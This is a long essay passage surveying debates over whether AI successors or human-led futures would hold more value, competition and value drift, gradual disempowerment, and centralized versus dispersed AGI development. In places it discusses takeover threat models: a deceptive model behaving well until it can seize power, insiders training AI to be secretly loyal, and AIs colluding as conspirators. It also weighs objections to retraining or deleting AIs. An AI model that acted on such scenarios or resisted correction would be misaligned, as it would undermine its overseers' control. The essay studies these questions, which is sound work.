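But two civilizations can differ in expected value even when we are uncertain which would be better. Suppose there is a 60% chance that V_A is 0.2 and a 40% chance that it is 1.2. The expected value is 0.6, and a one-point cut is still worth 0.004. For the two civilizations to have equal expected value, the better outcome would have to be worth 2.2 instead of 1.2. Barnett's 30–40% chance that alignment is harmful therefore doesn't settle the main question, because the size of the possible gain matters as much as its probability.

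### Whether value comes from those who aim at it

Ryan Greenblatt objected to Barnett's argument that nearly all value would come from agents who deliberately try to create good lives, and very little from the side effects of an economy. He expects economic production to use only a tiny fraction of the available computing power. A computer running the best experiences its designers could devise might also hold far more well-being than one running a factory.

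Suppose altruists use 1% of a civilization's computing power to create good lives, and this produces 1,000 times as much value per unit of computing power as ordinary activity. The altruists then contribute 10 units of value and everybody else 0.99, so the altruists supply 91% of the total. An AI civilization with the same economy and no altruists would have a V_A of about 0.09. If 2% of its computing power went to altruism of equal quality, V_A would be about 1.9. A small difference in how many agents care about others can therefore outweigh all the other differences between the two societies.

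Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect humans to do better on this measure. Some very rich people already devote much of their wealth to what they call altruism. People who think carefully about ethics for a long time may come to agree, while AIs could end up with odd, specific values left over from training. Even two agents who both want to create good experiences might disagree so much about what is good that, with the same computing power, one produces only a hundredth as much value by the other's standards. He also thinks a minority with moral aims would be enough. If people competing for status hold 90% of wealth, they may spend it on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving computing power cheap for the holders of the other 10%, who want it for moral reasons.

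Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts too, since an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much to the utilitarian sum as one that gives the same experience to someone else. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents have little reason to create many more beings, and that some ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient use of a galaxy. He also doubted that current training methods would produce AIs that care about their own experiences. Elsewhere, Barnett said that some common beliefs about humans, such as that their values converge on reflection or that they grow kinder as they get richer, seemed based more on hope than on evidence. Neither of them offered much evidence, and Greenblatt said that his comments explained what the argument should be about but did not make a full case for human control.

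Shah supported Greenblatt with a toy model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, all built from ordinary human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and an aligned AI gives each of those equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random selection from the million. If it holds S sets, yours is among them with probability S/1,000,000 and then gets a weight of 1/S, so its expected weight is one in a million whatever S is. Your values therefore get a thousand times more expected weight with the aligned AI.

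The result depends on the draw being random. Barnett thinks the wish to create many good experiences is simple enough that many kinds of minds could arrive at it, especially minds trained on human writing. He guesses GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person. He also asked whether Shah would worry as much about the next generation of humans, given that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah would worry somewhat, but he expects to have more in common with future people than with unaligned AIs.

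In the same discussion, Barnett argued that AIs might lack the intuitions that lead humans to reject utilitarian conclusions. Shah replied that AIs might also lack the intuitions that make some humans utilitarians, such as those that come from feeling pain and having empathy. An AI with neither set of intuitions wouldn't be a utilitarian. Shah's argument seems stronger, because a lack of objections to a goal isn't enough to produce that goal.

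### Keeping the choice open

If nobody knows whether V_A is higher than V_H, it may be better to wait and find out. A commenter on Barnett's analysis argued that even total utilitarians should support alignment for this reason. Humans with an aligned AI could still hand control to other AIs later, whereas human extinction would be irreversible.

The advantage of waiting depends on what humans would do with the choice. In the earlier case, V_A has a 60% chance of being 0.2 and a 40% chance of being 1.2. If humans would discover the true value and hand over to AIs whenever AIs would do better, a human-led future is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.08. If they would hand over only 10% of the time when they should, it is worth 1.008. Barnett objects that the argument gives human values an unearned special status. He also denies that delay is neutral, since the present generation will die and be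 replaced either way. This is a fair objection to counting on a large gain from waiting. But in the example a human-led future is still worth at least 1, compared with 0.6 for immediate replacement, so the main reason to prefer it doesn't depend on that gain.

Forethought also considers handing the future to AIs that pursue what is objectively good. It argues that this would only need to be better than the default, which is likely to be far from the best possible future. It also suggests a deal in which current values govern our own region of space while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as they can. Humans would have to be alive and in a position to bargain to make such a deal, so the idea adds more to V_H than to V_A.

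In 2018, Christiano asked whether an unaligned AI could be a good successor, which was his best guess at the time for the most important question in moral philosophy. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarizes his post as distinguishing AIs whose suffering should concern us from AIs whose preferences it would be good to satisfy. A mind could easily be in the first group but not the second. Replying to comments, Christiano said that an AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences. He thought that if you wouldn't be glad to see an AI get what it wants, you probably won't get much value by luck, even if the things it wants happen to be conscious. Greenblatt later relied on much the same idea.

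Christiano's example of a good successor is a simulated civilization. Developers would simulate the Earth, wait for intelligent beings to evolve, and give them control of the real world shortly before they reached our level of technology. He called the plan implausible, but he thought the golden rule counted in favor of such beings, because in their place we would want the same chance. Humans could first test whether the beings were nice, meaning that they would make the same offer to others rather than risk extinction. Commenters pointed out that a civilization willing to hand control to anyone would be a bad choice, so humans would also have to test whom the beings would choose, and predicting that might be as hard as alignment.

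AIs that converge on liberal norms could still fail Christiano's test if they follow those norms only out of self-interest. They could treat others well while those others are strong enough to enforce the norms. But a civilization that keeps its contracts because cheats lose business has no such reason to be kind to simulated strangers, who can neither trade with it nor punish it.

He concluded that we should strongly prefer aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor. His reason was again the value of keeping options open.

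### Goals that form by accident

Nate Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, predicts that the first minds humans make will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clear goal inside. How such a mind eventually behaves would depend on how it resolved its inner conflicts. It might come to care about other minds' happiness, but nothing in that process makes this likely. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but goals don't get corrected in the same way, so a mind can be excellent at science and engineering and still want something worthless.

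On this account V_A is close to zero. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that several parts of human value are each indispensable. For instance, a future without boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever, and a future without consciousness would have nobody to enjoy it.

Carlsmith points out that arguments of this kind could lower V_H too. Human minds are also messy, and people resolve their inner conflicts in ways that depend on accidents. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would be worth almost nothing. Classical utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering agree about most everyday choices, but the first would fill the universe with pleasure and the second might prefer it empty. If small differences in values ruin the future when a powerful agent pursues them to the limit, then most people would ruin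 it by each other's standards.

A low chance that a human-led future goes well weakens the case for preventing extinction, even for someone who is sure that AIs would create nothing of value. On a scale where 1 is the best future by that person's values, a human-led future with a 10% chance of reaching 1 and no value otherwise has an expected value, V_H, of 0.1. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.001, instead of the 0.01 it would be worth if V_H were 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the value of a surviving future is also relevant to V_H. V_H would be higher if humans come to agree as they reflect, or if they share power so that no single set of values decides everything.

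AIs inside a human-led future affect V_H too. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being endangered by them. The welfare of an obedient workforce of a trillion minds that can suffer could matter more than all human happiness. So evidence that AIs have moral status could raise V_H as much as it raises V_A, or push V_H below zero, depending on how humans treat their AIs.

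### Tolerance and indifference

Many people feel it would be intolerant to object if AIs spent the future on projects we don't understand. Carlsmith agrees that this feeling reflects something important, but he thinks discussions of AI confuse two fears. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will steer the future according to their own values and leave it almost worthless.

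To separate them, he imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. They are also smarter and more productive than everyone else, and within a few decades they own most of the world without cheating anybody. They still respect other people's rights, and everyone else keeps an ample share, but most of the resources of the future go into paperclips.

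Carlsmith calls that outcome "a catastrophic waste of potential", even though nobody in the story has done anything wrong. A person can tolerate her neighbors' projects and still care a great deal about which projects fill the galaxies. She may compete with the paperclip lovers by working, saving and persuading, but being tolerant means not robbing or killing them just because she dislikes what they do with their property. If the AIs were sadists or slaveholders, she could use force against them, since tolerance doesn't extend to torture, even in private.

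The formula captures only his second fear. If AIs murder eight billion people and then build a valuable civilization, V_H − V_A could be zero. Adding the victims' lost years to the formula would still leave out the wrong done to them. Someone who puts V_A at 0.9 can therefore consistently want very strong defenses against AIs that would kill. She has less reason to use force against AIs that grow rich honestly, even if she expects them to use their wealth badly.

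Carlsmith thinks that AIs with moral status who already share the world with us should probably have some say in its future, even though their values differ from ours. This claim is about AIs that exist, and changing an AI's design before building it, or postponing building it, doesn't take anything from anyone the way robbing the paperclip lovers would. Tolerance therefore gives little reason to object to alignment research or delay before an AI exists, though it could become a serious objection to retraining or deleting the AI afterwards.

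## Judging whether competition would preserve or erode good values

AIs that keep every contract still compete, and competition could gradually remove whatever was good about their society. Two groups of AIs might start with equal wealth and each earn 5% a year on it. If the first spends a tenth of its income on music, friendship and care for the weak while the second reinvests everything, the first group's wealth grows by 4.5% a year and the second's by 5%. The second group would be about 2.6 times as rich as the first after 200 years and about 118 times as rich after 1,000.

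If the two groups are dividing a fixed stock of matter and energy, the first group will end up with less than 1% of it. Liberal norms don't prevent this because, as with the law-abiding paperclip lovers, nobody has stolen anything.

### When good values can keep pace

Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a public talk in July 2025. He assumes that humans will eventually be unable to compete with AIs as workers. He also sets aside the technical problem of alignment by assuming that people can direct AIs toward whatever they value. Human values could then still compete through the AIs that work for people, just as parents' values direct the work of a guard they hire to protect their children.

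On these assumptions, the first group in the savings example can keep up by reinvesting everything too and paying for the music later. The general idea is that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power, so their values don't put them at a disadvantage. Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer would build the same mines and spaceships, and would differ only in what they finally made with the material.

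Copying can still be wasteful. If two sides build huge arsenals because they fear each other, both would have preferred that each build a smaller one. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone would gain from an agreement.

The harder cases are those where copying a rival means giving up what made your values good. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a rival's lies. One that cares about humans has to protect their fragile bodies, while its rival can ignore them. If the cheapest workers are ones that suffer, a decent employer will have higher costs. Agents that stop to think about what they are doing may also lose to agents that don't.

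Carlsmith's extreme case is a value system he calls locust-like, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let a civilization reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would be reluctant to do this because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, so it might agree with its rivals that nobody should. An agent with locust-like values would have no reason to agree, because it has no other use for the galaxy.

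He admits that this is slightly unfair, because he gets to pick the worst possible rival, which may never exist. Still, an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that wants growth as a means to something else, so competition could make ordinary agents more like the locust.

A locust world might not be worthless. Its inhabitants would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith compares such a future to present-day nature, whose value people already disagree about. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

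### Whether defense beats attack in space

How much locusts could take depends on physics that nobody has worked out. If two civilizations set off in opposite directions and one travels 1% faster, it covers only about 3% more volume by any given date (1.01³). But if both head for the same galaxy a billion light-years away, and the slower one travels at half the speed of light, the faster one arrives about 20 million years earlier.

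What happens next depends on whether the first to arrive can keep the galaxy. If attack beats defense, a good civilization would have to keep devoting much of its resources to weapons, and an arms treaty with locusts is unlikely because they don't mind using resources this way. If defense beats attack, a good civilization could protect its territory with few resources and use the rest for what it values. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defense has the advantage, because attackers would have to send so much over such long distances. The commenter inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value.

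That estimate seems low, because strong defenses help whoever arrives first, and locusts are good at that. Suppose locusts would get half of space if defense is strong and all of it if defense is weak. With an 80% chance that defense is strong, the expected loss is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%, or 60%. A good civilization could reduce the loss by racing too, but it would have to start before it had thought much about what it wanted the galaxies for. The same discussion also covered vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could start one, ordinary defenses wouldn't protect anyone.

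Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to prevent locust-like values from gaining power, although he finds the necessary controls frightening.

### Futures that nobody chose

Competition can transform a society even if none of its agents are as strange as locusts. Assadi calls it an "evolutionary future" when competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad.

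Assadi's main example is farming. A piece of land could feed more farmers than foragers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. The farmers only wanted what most people want, such as food for their children.

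Competition seems weaker now. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions have probably slowed their growth. But Assadi gives two reasons why competition may not stay weak. Incomes are far above subsistence, but if growth in wealth eventually stops, a rising population could bring them back down. Technology has also changed too quickly for the institutions best suited to one period to displace the others before the next period began. If technology stops changing, the best-suited institutions will have time to do so. Digital minds could speed this up, since their owners could edit them and make any number of copies of whichever version worked hardest.

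He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but that nobody wants to spread. Separate powers could agree to do the same, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they limited licenses and took turns at the best spots, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. Or defense could be so strong that a society could safely ignore its competitors. The sea once protected the Andaman Islanders in this way, because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

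If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defense),

where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier conditions are absent. If each condition has a one-in-three chance, the result is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The true figure could be higher, since a world government might exist and do nothing about competition, or might collapse after a million years. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers. His point is that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, and in this example you would have to put each condition at about 78% to get the result down to 1%.

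Belief in AI cooperation mostly affects the second term. Someone who is 90% sure that AIs could make and keep agreements of this kind, but leaves the other two conditions at one in three, gets about 4% instead of 30%. So AIs' ability to cooperate very closely is a reason for hope here, although it also makes them more dangerous as conspirators.

Assadi thinks 90% would be too confident. Future AIs may understand their own neural networks no better than we understand our brains, and technology may help deception as much as transparency. He cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code for checking that a country was dismantling nuclear warheads. The code had to look honest to expert judges but secretly cheat. The winning program could classify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.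 Two AIs that built a third to enforce their treaty would have to rule out tricks like this, and each would have a motive to try one.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Assadi is mostly concerned with the very long run, but a similar process could begin as soon as AIs can do most jobs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could end in an existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Firms that replace their workers with AI undercut firms that don't, so demand for human labor falls. The state then gets most of its revenue from AI profits and has less reason to respond to what its citizens want. AIs also control a growing share of resources and make more economic decisions, so human preferences have less influence on markets. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

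*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a lot of essential work, governments would continue to need them.

Oil states are the usual evidence for the claim about governments. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live on oil revenue and have little incentive to look after their people, most of whom live in abject poverty. That description is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a great deal on their citizens but give them little political power. These two countries better fit the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which accepts that taxing AI could prevent starvation and doubts only that people would keep their influence.

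Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that voters don't want to starve and democracies respond to such pressure by redistributing income. The demand for redistribution would be unusually strong if AI threatened most people's jobs and not just those of a poor minority. Redistribution would also give businesses a reason to keep serving people. If AI produced 95% of all income and ordinary people earned the other 5%, a 40% tax on AI income, paid out to them, would raise their share to 43%. They would then still be very important customers, even though they produced almost nothing.

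Goldstein and Salib also think the comparison with oil states is a mistake. The comparison draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi's account of states that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A typical Gulf state owns its oil. If citizens own the AI, the state has to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today. Goldstein and Salib mention Norway, which has a lot of oil and a responsive government. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so its example is most encouraging for countries whose institutions are already strong when AI arrives.

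### Whether it matters who owns the AI

The threat of a tax strike protects ordinary people only if they own a large share of the AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why they might not. Labor is spread out because each person has one brain and can't accumulate more. Capital is much more concentrated, and ownership of AI services is more concentrated still. If ten people own most of the AI, only those ten can threaten the government with a tax strike.

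Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would itself spread ownership, since people could use the money to buy shares in AI. They add that even if one private company owned everything, a politician who needed a majority of votes could easily win them by taxing or expropriating the company. This would hurt growth, but most voters would be better off. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on a similar assumption when it says that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

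The second answer shows that concentrated ownership needn't be fatal in a working democracy, but *Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether democracy would keep working. Goldstein and Salib use a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich accept democratic taxation because the poor might otherwise revolt. If AIs do the work and also staff the police and army, a revolt may have no chance of success. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap new weapons might keep citizens dangerous, and that AIs with their own goals might refuse to serve the rulers or want redistribution for themselves. Neither possibility is a very reassuring basis for democracy, and the second helps humans only if the AIs want to share with them.

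Their argument also works better for countries that have AI companies than for countries that don't. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where foreigners own the AI and collect a rent (profit above the competitive level) worth about an eighth of output. If they reinvest the rent in the country, ownership of its capital shifts abroad by about 70%. If they take it all home, ownership doesn't shift, but output falls to 70–75% of what it would have been. Voters in such a country can't expropriate a company whose computers and staff are abroad, though they can tax its sales to them. But the country that hosts the company would receive large rents from abroad through a few firms, which makes it more like Beblawi's oil states than Goldstein and Salib allow.

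In the same simulation, competition among AI suppliers reduces foreign ownership much as a tax does. But competition eliminates the rent, so the government has less to collect and pay out. Having many developers could therefore spread ownership while making people depend more on low prices than on transfers.

Taxes can also put a country at a disadvantage. When the simulated AI suppliers respond to the tax, output falls to about 78% of the untaxed level. In an economy growing by 10% a year, that sets the country back less than three years, which most countries could probably tolerate. But if redistribution also reduced growth from 10% to 9%, the country's economy would be 63% as large after 50 years as that of an untaxed rival that started at the same size, and 16% as large after 200 years. A state that looks after its people would then fall behind, like the music lovers who couldn't match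 their rivals' savings.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. Acting early is sensible because people have the most bargaining power while the economy still needs their work. But a later government could repeal the tax. Giving people shares in AI early might be harder to reverse, since a government would have to take property from millions of owners instead of stopping a payment.

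### Trade between groups with different values

If people do keep some power, they will still disagree about how to use it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and ask whether people would still reach one.

They doubt that nearly everyone would come to agree on the right values. People now agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. If people had much more power over the world, their aims could diverge as sharply as those of classical utilitarians and people who want only to reduce suffering.

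Trade is more promising, because groups often want different things. Two groups of humans could divide space much as humans and AIs might, with one keeping the Milky Way for a pleasant, familiar life and the other filling distant galaxies with happy minds. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one started as a small minority. Groups that want the same galaxies might also find a use that suits both. For example, hedonists and people who prize wisdom might create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

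Here are some invented examples in which two groups start with half the resources each. The figures give what each group achieves, as a share of what it could achieve alone if it controlled everything:

| What the groups want | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| One is easily satisfied, the other wants unlimited resources | 99% and 50% | 99% and 99% |
| Both want unlimited resources for incompatible uses | 50% each | 50% each |
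| Both want unlimited resources, and a shared use is 80% as good for each | 50% each | 80% each |
| As in the second row, but working together makes resources go 30% further | 50% each | 65% each |

The second row is the main difficulty for Forethought. If both groups value each additional galaxy as much as the last and don't mind waiting, neither has anything to offer that the other would accept. This case could become common, because as people become richer, they may shift their spending toward whatever they can never get enough of. People who want unlimited resources needn't be altruists, since they might want shrines to themselves or more galaxies than their neighbors. Billionaires today give away only about 6% of a plausible estimate of their investment income.

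The last row represents an objection from Goldstein and Salib, who say that Forethought treats the total as fixed and ignores specialization and innovation. One civilization might be better at propulsion and another at turning matter into computers. By trading, they could reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands, and get more use out of the ones they had, so even agents with unlimited appetites would want to trade.

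They are right that such agents have reasons to trade, but trade does little for a group that starts with almost nothing. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would make up about 1% of the people who want unlimited resources. If the altruists get 1% of the galaxies and trade makes everyone's resources go 30% further, they achieve as much as they would have with 1.3% of the galaxies and no trade. The other groups also gain, but by the altruists' standards most of the universe is still wasted.

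Goldstein and Salib are less worried by this because they measure welfare mainly by how well people satisfy their preferences. They reject Carlsmith's assumption that a good future needs powerful agents who aim at good things, because markets can serve selfish people well. But they concede that their case is weaker if welfare consists of something else, such as pleasure or friendship, because markets would satisfy whichever preferences survive, and those might have little to do with welfare.

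Trade could also fail if only a few people hold power, because a minority view may not be represented among them. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the right view, and chance decides who gets power. At least one of 10,000 powerful people would almost certainly hold it, but if there were only ten, the chance that any of them did would be about 1%. A majority could also ban something that it doesn't care about but that a minority values highly.

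Threats are another danger. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice is indifferent to it, Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many animals. Suppose a given amount of resources can do ten times as much harm as good. If people spend 2% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm cancels about a fifth of the good that the other 98% could do. Liberal norms might forbid such threats, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a law against them or that such a law would last.

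After considering all this, MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity survives would have about 5–10% of the value it could have. He put it below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and the prospect of trade is one reason he became more optimistic. The estimate is a judgment with no calculation behind it, and it depends heavily on the assumption that good futures are a narrow target. Someone who would be content with a rich, free and peaceful civilization would give a much higher figure.

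### Whether a change of values is a loss

Robin Hanson doubts that we should try so hard to prevent values from changing. He thinks the enormous changes in human values so far came more from competition and circumstance than from careful reflection. Even without AI, our distant descendants would probably have values we found strange. In a passage quoted in *disentangling our terminal and instrumental values*, he says that future AIs will be "literally our descendants", not competing aliens. He thinks it would be a mistake to fight them because they are strange. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz says Hanson sees fear of AI as part of a more general fear of the future and of changing values.

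This is a useful challenge to anyone who compares AIs with today's humans. If human values would drift just as far without AI, part of what people fear losing to AI would disappear anyway. That drift would also make a human-led future less valuable, which would narrow its advantage over a successor civilization.

Values have always changed, but that doesn't show that the changes were good. A comment on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* points out that earlier humans wouldn't have endorsed the drift either. Most of them couldn't stop it, and the foragers who lost their land to farmers presumably would have stopped it if they could. People today may approve of the result, but as Forethought notes, we got our values from the same process, so we would probably approve of whatever it had produced.

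The speed at which values change also matters. If AI developers release a new generation every year, 80 generations could pass in one human lifetime, as many as humans go through in about 2,000 years. People in the past saw only a small part of the change in values over such a long period, and they could usually pass on much of what they cared about to their children. With AI, someone alive now could live through all 80 generations of change, which could affect how AIs treat them in their old age.

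Hanson's second argument doesn't require anyone to like the changes. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book, responds to the warning that immortal AIs might fix one set of values forever. MacAskill proposed a long period of reflection before humanity took any irreversible steps. Hanson replies that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change all the time. Software doesn't die either, but it still decays as programmers modify it. For values to stay fixed, somebody would have to take over the world and prevent every deviation, and he thinks the usual story of how an AI might do this is unlikely.

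Hanson accepts that competition could eventually make values converge on whatever is fittest. But he guesses that they would converge much faster under an authority strong enough to restrain competition and enforce a long reflection, because many people would want that authority to protect the values they already hold. He says MacAskill's book doesn't consider this risk. However, Hanson doesn't estimate how much longer convergence would take under competition, and a slow convergence on locust-like values could still be worse than a fast one on the values of a fairly decent government.

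## Weighing centralized against decentralized development

An authority strong enough to stop destructive competition would also be strong enough to do great harm. In late 2024, Forethought tried to work out which danger would be greater if all Western AGI projects merged into one while China remained a rival.

### What a merger would change

Developers that fear losing their lead have a reason to skimp on safety, and a merger would remove their closest competitors. Forethought expects a merger to help less than it might seem, because teams inside a single project can race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. A company may look for faults in a rival's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, or build safer products because customers prefer them.

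Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top" and gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, and he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence and its safety practices are still far from adequate.

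Centralizing Western AI development could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Suppose the United States leads by 12 months, and pooling all Western computing power brings AGI 4 months closer. The lead grows to 16 months, and the project could use more of it for safety work. But if China responds by merging its own projects and gains 6 months, the lead shrinks to 10. China might also try to slow the Western project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could find it politically difficult to slow down at the most important time to do so.

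It is also unclear whether centralizing AI development would improve security. A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to break into, and it could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come earlier, before its defenses were ready. If it grew very large, it would have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought concludes that a merger would be better at stopping ordinary thieves than at stopping China, which has the skill to steal a model's weights and would have more reason to do so after a merger.

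Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power and so make a coup easier. With few outside experts to notice, insiders could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. They could also keep the best systems for themselves.

The note's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. Its best guess is that centralizing would be bad on balance, because the added risk of dictatorship outweighs fairly small gains in safety. This depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter and add three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8%, the merger removes two points of risk and adds three, but if it is 40%, the merger removes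 ten and adds three. People who agree on a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to have one because they estimate the takeover risk differently.

Forethought also assumed governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing between companies. That assumption looks optimistic two years later, since the main federal arrangement with the leading American developers is a voluntary agreement.

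None of this depends on AIs cooperating. Perfectly obedient AIs would make a coup easier, since the insiders would no longer need soldiers or officials who might refuse orders. So someone who is unconvinced by the evidence for norm convergence can still prefer several developers if she fears the leaders of a single project more than she fears a race.

### What central control could achieve

The best argument for central control is that competitors often can't pause without falling behind. Suppose a company wants six months to study a new model before using it to build the next one. If its closest rival is two months behind, the company will lose its lead long before it finishes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. A merged Western project could therefore take the full six months and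 still be level with China or slightly ahead, without needing anyone else to agree to slow down.

A central authority could also apply one safety standard everywhere, which matters most when the least careful developer determines the level of risk. If someone publishes the weights of a model that can design a pandemic virus, no court can recall the copies. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists this risk among the dangers of the decentralized world it favors, along with repeated takeover attempts and traps in which everyone does something they would all prefer nobody did. In the very long run, a central authority might also be the only body able to stop the spread of the locust-like values Carlsmith describes.

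According to the essay, some people also favor central control because the United States could use its present advantage to lock in Enlightenment values worldwide before China catches up. This argument is weaker than the others. Those values include the freedom to criticize and replace a government, which would be hard to preserve under a power that nobody could challenge. Other countries would also have good reason to resist, perhaps by force.

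The essay argues that a single project would have safety problems of its own. It would give attackers and extortionists one target, and the prospect of ultimate power would attract ruthless people. Fewer outsiders would test its models, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to escape notice. The essay points out that members of the public have often found faults in released models that hired testers missed. This supports wider testing for faults that show up in ordinary use, but a model waiting for a chance to seize power could behave well for a million users as easily as for a hundred testers. The essay also associates centralized rule with totalitarianism and genocide, but history is a limited guide because every totalitarian state so far has had foreign rivals.

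Some advocates of strong control would rather have no project. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar argues that slowing development is not enough because humans could not control such systems. A ban avoids Forethought's main objection, because there would be no all-powerful project for anyone to capture. But it would still require a state that could inspect any large datacenter, and an American ban would not bind China.

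The international project that Forethought modeled on Intelsat would let development continue under a treaty. It could hold back its own members and would be less likely than a purely American project to provoke them. But its members would have to trust it to give up its monopoly, whereas a ban would never create a monopoly. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence should prefer the ban. The international project makes more sense for someone who thinks developers could learn to control a superintelligence given enough time.

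### The liberal alternative

In August 2026, Goldstein and Salib published the fullest recent defense of dispersed power. They argue that liberalism, by which they mean a market economy under democratic government, is the best system even for a future of advanced AI and space settlement. They examine whether such a future would undermine the standard arguments for markets and democracy.

Goldstein and Salib begin with the knowledge an economy depends on, which is scattered among millions of people, such as which workshop has a spare machine or how much a family would pay for a quieter home. Soviet planners were bad at collecting such facts. An AI planner could process far more data, but Goldstein and Salib, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, say this would solve only part of the problem, because people often can't say what they know or want until they face a real choice at a real price.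 A family may only discover what quiet is worth to them when they have to choose between two apartments. On this view, markets help produce the information that a planner would need.

An AI that had observed people for years might predict many of these choices, though it would have less evidence about entirely new products. The larger problem is that the argument is about the whole economy, and AI development is only one industry. A single project could build the underlying models while thousands of companies competed to adapt them, and most of the benefit Hayek described would remain.

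Goldstein and Salib also expect early AI monopolies to fade, as those of Standard Oil and U.S. Steel did. High prices encourage others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up a company that becomes too powerful. AI may be different because a company with the best AI might invent the substitutes itself, whereas owning most of the oil did not make Standard Oil better than everyone else at inventing.

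Goldstein and Salib favor democracy partly because it can correct errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib think this will become more valuable because the future will be harder to predict and a bad ruler might live for centuries. But elections correct only mistakes that leave voters alive and still able to vote, so they couldn't correct a government's decision to allow the release of an AI that killed everyone.

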